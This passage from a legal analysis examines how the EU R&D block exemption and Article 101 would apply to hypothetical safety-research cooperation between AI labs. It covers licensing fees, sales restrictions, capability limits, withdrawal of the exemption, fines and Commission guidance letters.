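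The analogy with AI is closest where labs agree on how much safety is enough. Suppose A, B and C told each other at project meetings that each planned six weeks of safety testing before its next release. None would have much reason to spend eight, because each would know its rivals were stopping at six. The analogy would be closer still if they agreed that passing the joint suite was enough and that nobody would advertise stricter tests. The contract can guard against this with a sentence such as "The suite is a minimum, and each party remains free to test further, to publish the results and to advertise them."

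A limit on capability has the same form as the carmakers' agreement, because the labs would promise not to use the full potential of a technology they have. Its purpose is very different. The carmakers held back cleaner exhaust that would have benefited the public, while the labs would hold back something they consider dangerous. Article 8 has no exception for good motives, so that difference has to be considered in an individual assessment.

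The case also has limits as a precedent. The carmakers acknowledged their involvement and settled, so they did not contest the Commission's reasoning. Ashurst notes that the Commission dropped a second accusation, about particle filters for petrol cars, because the evidence was insufficient.

### One fee for the test suite

Article 8(c) prohibits the partners from fixing the prices or licence fees they charge outsiders for the results. The exception again applies when a joint body, or an outsider the partners appoint together, handles the distribution or licensing. The partners may then set the price for their immediate customers.

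| Who sells or licenses the suite | May the partners agree on one fee? |
|---|---|
| A joint company | Yes, for the company's direct customers |
| An outside firm they appoint together | Yes, for that firm's direct customers |
| Each partner separately | No |
| Firm E alone, under an exclusive licence | Probably not |

In the last row, leaving sales to E is a form of joint exploitation, but E is a partner, not an outsider or a joint body. The labs should therefore let E decide what to charge its customers. They can still agree on what E pays them for the licence and on the price of any tests E runs for them, because outsiders don't pay either of these prices.

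The exception covers only immediate customers. If the joint company licensed the suite to a cloud provider, it could set the fee the provider paid but not the price the provider charged its own customers.

The rule could affect even software that the partners give away. If they release the tracing software together under a free licence, the exception for joint licensing should apply. But a clause forbidding each partner to charge for its own version would fix the price at zero, with no joint licensing to justify it. The partners do not need that clause, since customers are unlikely to pay much for software they can download for free.

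B and E must also not discuss the prices of their older tools. Article 8(c) covers only the products and technologies that come out of the research, but coordinating other prices would be ordinary price-fixing between competitors.

### No sales to certain countries or customers

Under the Regulation, a sale is passive if it responds to a customer's unsolicited request, and all other sales are active. Bidding in a public tender counts as passive. According to the European Commission's Guidelines, active selling includes targeted advertising and offering a website in a language not commonly used where the seller is based.

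Article 8(d) prohibits restrictions on where or to whom a partner may make passive sales. Under Article 8(e), the contract may restrict active sales only in territories, or to customers, that it has allocated exclusively to one partner. Suppose only B may actively sell the suite in France, and only E in Germany. The contract can stop B from advertising in Germany, but not from answering a German bank that writes to it. If the contract gives nobody exclusive rights in Poland, it cannot stop either partner from advertising there.

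A safety consortium might have a better reason for refusing customers. The partners may not want anyone to sell the hacking tests to a company that builds surveillance tools, or to buyers in a particular country. But a ban that covers unsolicited requests is a passive sales restriction, and Article 8(d) has no exception for dangerous customers. Article 8(d) also does not mention the EU's internal market, unlike the two items on resale that follow it. A cautious lawyer would therefore avoid banning sales to countries outside the EU too, even though such a ban might not affect competition in Europe.

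There are three better ways to write the clause:

- **Refer to the law.** The contract can require each partner to comply with the sanctions and export controls that apply to it.
- **Limit the use.** "No use for surveillance" restricts a field of use, while "no sales to surveillance companies" restricts customers. The Commission states in recital 19 that limits on the field of use are not customer restrictions. A use that every partner gives up still raises the problem described in the section on access.
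- **License through one body.** Article 8(d) allows the partners to license the results exclusively to another party. A joint company that they control is a connected undertaking and so arguably counts as one. It could then apply a single security policy, for example that customers must keep the tasks on a system with controlled access.

The third option suits the evaluation project, which already needs someone to keep the tasks secret. The company would still need an objective reason for each refusal, or the partners would risk having the exemption withdrawn.

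### The two resale clauses

The last two items in Article 8 protect trade between EU countries. Article 8(f) prohibits requiring a partner to turn away customers in its own territory because they would resell the products elsewhere in the EU. Article 8(g) prohibits requirements that make it hard for users or resellers to get the products from other resellers in the EU. The Commission's example is a guarantee that applies only if the customer buys in a particular Member State. A software equivalent would be a licence key that stopped working when a German customer bought it from a Dutch reseller.

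The evaluation partners might want to forbid customers from passing the secret tasks on to anyone. This is probably acceptable if customers receive a licence for their own use, because the ban would protect a secret wherever the customer is based and would not separate national markets. If the partners appoint resellers, they should leave the resellers free to sell throughout the EU.

### Clauses that lose only their own exemption

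The Commission does not assume that the two kinds of clause covered by Article 9 are generally beneficial, but it does not consider them serious enough to remove the exemption from the whole agreement. Each clause needs an individual assessment, and the rest of the agreement stays exempt if the clause can be severed and the other conditions are met.

The first such clause is a promise not to challenge the validity of intellectual property rights. Suppose Lab B owns a patent on a tracing technique, and researchers at University U find an older paper that describes the same technique. The patent office may have granted the patent by mistake, and U is unusually well placed to notice. The Commission therefore does not want contracts to prevent such challenges once the research is complete. For patents on the project's own results, this applies once the agreement ends. Article 9 does allow a clause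 that lets B terminate the agreement if U challenges the patent.

The second clause is a promise not to license outsiders to make the contract products or apply the contract technology. The exemption allows this promise if the agreement provides for at least one partner to exploit the results in the EU, and that partner will actually sell to outsiders there.

A ban on giving the results to developers of open-weight models could fall under this rule. If each lab uses the tracing method only on its own models, nobody offers the results to outsiders, and the ban is an excluded restriction. The labs can still rely on the exemption for the rest of the contract. If a joint company licenses the method to other developers in the EU, the ban complies with Article 9.

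Article 8(d) may be a bigger problem, because open-weight developers are a group of customers and the ban would stop each partner from granting them a licence even on request. The labs could reply that Article 9 treats a ban on all outside licences more leniently, so it would be odd to punish a narrower ban more severely. That is a good argument, but neither the Regulation nor the Guidelines settles the point, and the labs would risk the whole exemption by relying on it. Many open-weight developers also compete with A, B and C, so an authority might see the ban as a way to keep a useful tool from rivals.

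Offering everyone the same terms would be better: "Any developer may have a licence if it keeps the secret tasks confidential." An open-weight developer can accept this, because it can publish its model's parameters without publishing the tests. Excluding such developers could also make people less safe, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, which makes testing it beforehand especially valuable.

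Labs that insist on the ban should at least make it severable. Article 9 does not define when a clause can be severed, but severing one will be harder if other terms depend on it, for example if A pays a higher fee because open-weight rivals cannot get the method. The labs should put the ban in its own clause and state that the remaining terms apply without it.

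## What happens when a condition fails or the exemption is withdrawn

Joint research by Labs A, B and C that improves AI models fails the market share test, but that does not make it illegal. In recital 17, the European Commission rejects any presumption that an agreement outside the Regulation breaks Article 101(1) or fails Article 101(3). The labs have to examine whether the agreement restricts competition and, if it does, whether it meets the four conditions for an exception.

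An agreement that meets every condition in the Regulation can still lose the exemption later, because the Commission and national competition authorities can withdraw it.

### Whether the project restricts competition

Many safety projects should need no exception. Basic research generally does not restrict competition. Research whose results the partners use separately rarely restricts it either, unless the project weakens competition in innovation. So if each lab applies the tracing method to its own models, the main question is whether the labs still compete in research.

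Market shares matter less here than under the exemption. The European Commission sets no share above which it assumes harm, though the risk grows with the partners' combined strength. When research aims to improve an existing product, the Commission expects effects on that product's market only if the partners are strong together, new companies find it hard to enter, and the remaining suppliers cannot keep the partners in check. A, B and C are clearly strong, so they would have to argue that new companies can enter easily or that the remaining suppliers can keep them in check.

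They could also argue that a tracing tool is a minor input to an AI model, so the effects on the market for models are likely to be limited. This argument would be awkward for a lab that had told the public that interpretability is essential to safe AI.

A large company's size can matter even when its research partner is tiny. The Commission warns about a major supplier cooperating with a small or potential competitor whose new technology threatens the supplier's position. If Lab A did joint research with a start-up that was about to launch models with readable reasoning, an authority might suspect Lab A of trying to delay the launch.

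For research that is years from a product, the Commission considers how many outsiders have competing projects and how close the partners are to a launch. It may measure the partners' strength by research spending, patents or patent citations. Patents are probably a poor measure for interpretability, where researchers tend to publish. An authority would learn more from the number of researchers and their access to large models.

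### The vehicle component example

Example 3 of the Guidelines describes an agreement that fails the market share test. The two engineering companies from the earlier section on competitors combine their research on a vehicle component in a joint venture. Their combined market share is 35%, so the block exemption does not apply.

The joint venture reduces the number of independent research efforts, but the Commission thinks it is unlikely to restrict competition appreciably. Even if it did, the project would probably meet the four conditions. Developing a fuel-saving component faster is a benefit, and customers will probably share in it because there are other manufacturers.

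| Vehicle components | Labs A, B and C |
|---|---|
| The partners have 35% | They have 53% |
| Three other significant manufacturers | Depends on who holds the remaining 47% |
| A major manufacturer has launched a new version or upgrade in each of the last three years | New models appear more often |
| Each partner makes and sells its own components | The same, if each lab trains and sells its own models |
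| The partners combine their research on improving the component | They combine safety research and still compete on capability |

The comparison is fairly encouraging for B and C, because the 31% of coding assistants assumed for them earlier is a smaller market share than the engineering companies had. It is less encouraging for any project that includes A, which has 30% by itself.

### The four conditions applied to safety research

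Some of the arguments that safety researchers find most natural carry little weight under the four conditions.

The Commission accepts faster development, wider dissemination of knowledge and lower costs as typical benefits. But a lab's savings from closing its own team count for little unless the partners can show that the joint work is quicker or more likely to succeed. A project that combines U's theory, E's testing experience and a lab's models has a better case than three labs with near-identical teams. Publishing the results also strengthens the case.

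The Commission considers hardcore restrictions unlikely to pass the indispensability test. If the labs still want to ban the use of their findings for capabilities research, their best argument is that no lab would have shared its methods without the ban. They would need evidence from the time of the negotiations, such as a lab's written refusal to join on other terms. They would also need to explain why a limit on named commercial fields would not have been enough.

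Consumers must receive a fair share of the agreement's benefits, enough to outweigh the harm from reduced competition. The Commission thinks partners with more market power are less likely to pass on enough of the gains. This is a problem for the largest labs, which would also find it difficult to put a value on a disaster that did not happen.

The partners must not be able to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products, and the Commission also considers competition in innovation when it applies this test.

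A common limit on capability would be especially hard to reconcile with the last condition. The limit reduces the danger only if nearly every leading lab accepts it, which would mean that nearly all of them had stopped competing beyond it. The labs could reply that they would still compete on price, reliability and everything below the limit. That is a serious argument, but the agreement's purpose would still be to restrict technical development.

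An exception under Article 101(3) lasts only as long as the four conditions hold, so the partners have to repeat the assessment when the facts change. The Commission makes an allowance for irreversible steps. If the labs close their separate interpretability teams in 2027, when enough outside teams are doing comparable work, and most of those outside teams stop in 2029, the decision to merge the teams remains lawful. The labs cannot easily revive the old projects, but any joint sales could still become unlawful.

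### When an authority can withdraw the exemption

Article 10 of the Regulation lists five situations in which the European Commission may consider withdrawing the exemption. The list is not exhaustive.

1. The agreement leaves outsiders much less room to do research in related fields, for example because research capacity is scarce. Labs that hired most of the experienced interpretability researchers for one project could cause this.
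2. It substantially restricts outsiders' access to the market, for example through an exclusive licence. Firm E's exclusive right to sell the test suite could have this effect if customers came to expect scores from that suite.
3. The partners do not exploit the results in dealings with outsiders and have no objectively valid reason.
4. The resulting products face no effective competition in the EU or a substantial part of it. A very successful test suite might reach this position.
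5. The agreement substantially restricts innovation competition in a field, for example because few comparable independent projects exist. The Commission kept this in place of the three-efforts test it dropped.

The Commission can withdraw the exemption on its own initiative or after a complaint, and a testing firm that lost customers to the joint suite might well complain. Under Article 11, a national authority can also withdraw it, but only for its own territory and after consulting the Commission.

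Companies usually have to prove that their agreement meets the four conditions. To withdraw the exemption, however, the authority must prove that the agreement restricts competition and fails at least one of the conditions. This helps labs whose safety benefits are hard to quantify.

If the exemption is withdrawn, the agreement remains exempt for the period before the decision takes effect. The authority can also prohibit the agreement from then on and impose remedies, which might include changes to the partners' conduct or to the structure of a joint company.

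Withdrawals seem to be rare. The Guidelines cite only two, in cases about car sales and ice cream from 1991 and 1992.

### Merging the only teams in a field

In Example 1 of the Guidelines, two companies are the only ones developing a new electronic component. Each has a prototype and fears that only the first to launch will earn back its investment, so they form a joint venture to finish one prototype and abandon the other. They expect to launch in less than a year instead of about 18 months. The market share limit does not apply to them, as an earlier section explained, but their agreement would probably still lose its exemption.

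Without the agreement, the second company would probably have launched a rival product. The Commission accepts that an earlier launch is a benefit, but doubts that it outweighs the loss of that product and of the competition between the two. Consumers would not get a fair share of the benefit, and the Commission would probably withdraw the exemption and prohibit the agreement.

Suppose Labs A, B and C have the only three teams able to trace computations inside the largest private models. Each team is working on a different method and is about 18 months from usable software that would meet an entirely new demand. The labs merge the teams and keep only A's method. This is very close to Example 1, and having each lab use the software separately would not change that, because the companies in the example also sell the component independently.

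The labs' strongest reply is that their research may fail. Both companies in the example already had prototypes, but a tracing method that works on a small model may never work on a large one. Pooling staff and computing power could raise the chance that somebody succeeds.

If, for example, three teams each pursue a different method, and each method has an independent 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If the teams merged and pursued only one of the methods, they would have to raise its chance of working from 30% to about 66% to match the separate teams. The required increase is smaller if the methods are likely to fail for the same reason, but the merger would still remove competition between the teams.

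The labs would avoid most of this problem if the merged team continued with all three methods, or if the joint project left each lab with its own team. They would also be safer merging their teams earlier, while the outcome is still very uncertain, provided enough outsiders are doing comparable research. University teams that work only on small models may not count as comparable.

### What a wrong assessment costs

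If the labs wrongly conclude that the Regulation exempts their agreement, they have lacked its protection from the start. They can still argue that the agreement does not restrict competition or that it meets the four conditions, but they must prove the second claim years after signing, and they may not have kept the evidence.

- **Void clauses.** Under the Court of Justice's case law, the ban voids only the prohibited clauses if the rest of the contract can stand without them.
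- **Fines.** Under Regulation 1/2003, the Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover in the previous business year. On the revenue figures given earlier, the ceiling for Anthropic would be about $459 million based on 2025, and more than $3.3 billion based on the first nine months of 2026 alone. Actual fines are usually well below the ceiling.
- **Damages.** Anyone harmed by an infringement can claim full compensation in a national court. A testing firm that the joint suite had shut out of the market could do so. Under the EU's 2014 directive on damages, it could generally claim the whole loss from any one of the partners, with some protection for small companies.

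A careful legal opinion helps the labs avoid mistakes, but the Court of Justice held in *Schenker* (2013) that a company cannot escape a fine merely because its lawyer told it that its conduct was lawful.

The partners can reduce the risk by writing down their assessment on the day they sign. The record should give market shares for each plausible market, name the outside teams doing similar research, and explain why the project needs each restriction. They should review it every year and before any large change, such as a new member or a first sale.

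They can also remove the clauses that create most of the risk. If each lab keeps its own team, the partners publish the method and nobody promises anything about releases, an authority has little left to object to, even at 53%.

### Asking the Commission for a guidance letter

Companies can ask the Commission for informal guidance on a new or unresolved question. A notice has provided for this since 2004, and a 2022 revision made guidance somewhat easier to get, as Crowell & Moring's *The European Commission issues competition guidance in the transport sector* (2025) explains. The Commission first used the notice formally in July 2025, according to Freshfields' *European Commission gives informal guidance on port equipment sustainability agreement*.

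The Commission issued two guidance letters on 9 July 2025, one on cooperation to cut carbon emissions in European ports and the other on a group of car industry companies that negotiate patent licences together. Both projects were open and voluntary, but they involved purchasing or negotiation rather than research, so AI labs can learn little from either letter about merging teams. A third piece of guidance from that year, on a sustainability agreement in agriculture, was an opinion under separate rules.

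There appears to be no published letter on AI cooperation, and no sign that any AI lab has asked for one. The opportunity looks better than it did a few years ago. Wolters Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025* notes that the Commission has been inviting companies with novel initiatives to come forward. *Guidance in Uncharted Territory*, by the law firm Steptoe, describes the Commission as willing to engage early and fairly quickly, but recommends an informal approach only in some cases.

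A letter does not bind national courts or authorities, and it is only as reliable as the facts the companies supply. But the Commission does not normally fine companies that relied on one in good faith. The procedure would suit the labs, which could describe the interpretability project and ask whether a model that a lab trains with the tracing method is a "contract product". Whether they are within the market share limit may depend on the answer.

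### Whether safety cooperation should get more room

In *AI & Antitrust* (2021), written when the 2010 regulation still applied, Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield made an early case for paying attention to this problem. They saw cooperation between AI developers as a way to make AI safer, but found that some proposed forms of cooperation could conflict with EU competition law, and looked for ways to design them to avoid this.

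The argument for giving labs more room to cooperate has become stronger in one respect, because the largest labs do much of the relevant research and are the most likely to exceed the 25% market share threshold. Legislation also leaves gaps. Huijts argues that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, is as limited as the AI Act for models that a lab uses only internally. That is a reason to want labs to cooperate while they are still developing a model. But Huijts does not conclude that competition law should give way, and distinguishes safety cooperation from coordination that limits output or protects incumbents.

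Senior Commission figures took different positions within three days in September 2026:

- On 15 September, Henna Virkkunen, the executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, called an agreement to slow AI unrealistic because somebody would always want to speed it up, according to Diario de Ibiza's *Europa ve "poco realista" la propuesta de Anthropic de un acuerdo global* (2026). Virkkunen preferred an international agreement on safety rules.
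- On 16 September, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, called for pacing the most advanced models and promised closer safety cooperation with Canada, the United Kingdom and other like-minded countries, as Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reports.
- On 17 September, Teresa Ribera, who is responsible for competition, spoke in New York about keeping AI markets open. In the extract published by the European Commission, Ribera describes antitrust enforcement as the first line of defence and says a key aim has been to stop large technology companies from carrying their past dominance into AI.

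Virkkunen and von der Leyen both look to governments for safety cooperation, while Ribera is concerned about the power of the companies that would cooperate. None of the three offers rival labs an exemption in these statements. At the same event, a senior US official was more open, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Perlman (2026).

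The case against a special exemption is that competition also makes AI safer. Separate teams can catch each other's mistakes, and a lab that finds a better safety method can win customers with it. The Car Emissions cartel showed that engineers' meetings can turn into an agreement to do less. Another objection is about who should decide. Ribera said in a speech in Berlin in March 2026 that "parliaments decide on political priorities and trade-offs". On that view, if society wants less competition over capability in return for less risk, legislators should require it.

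This is a good argument against letting labs agree privately on limits to capability, but a weaker one against clearer rules for joint research, where the labs mainly need to know what is already lawful. Such rules could follow the Guidelines' approach to agreements on sustainability standards, which lists conditions under which the Commission considers harm to competition unlikely. These include open participation, freedom to go beyond the standard, no unnecessary exchange of sensitive information and fair access to the outcome. A similar safe harbour for safety research could also require that every partner keeps its own research team and decides alone when to release a model.

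The main danger of a safe harbour in the Guidelines is that large labs would use it as cover for restricting competition. The condition on separate teams would remove much of that risk, because the harm in Example 1 comes from abandoning a rival project. The safe harbour would also be easier to correct than a new exemption in legislation, although it would not bind the courts.

The European Commission has also been revising Regulation 1/2003, which governs how authorities enforce Article 101. A new version could give companies faster or more reliable guidance, but because the regulation is procedural, it would not change which agreements restrict competition.
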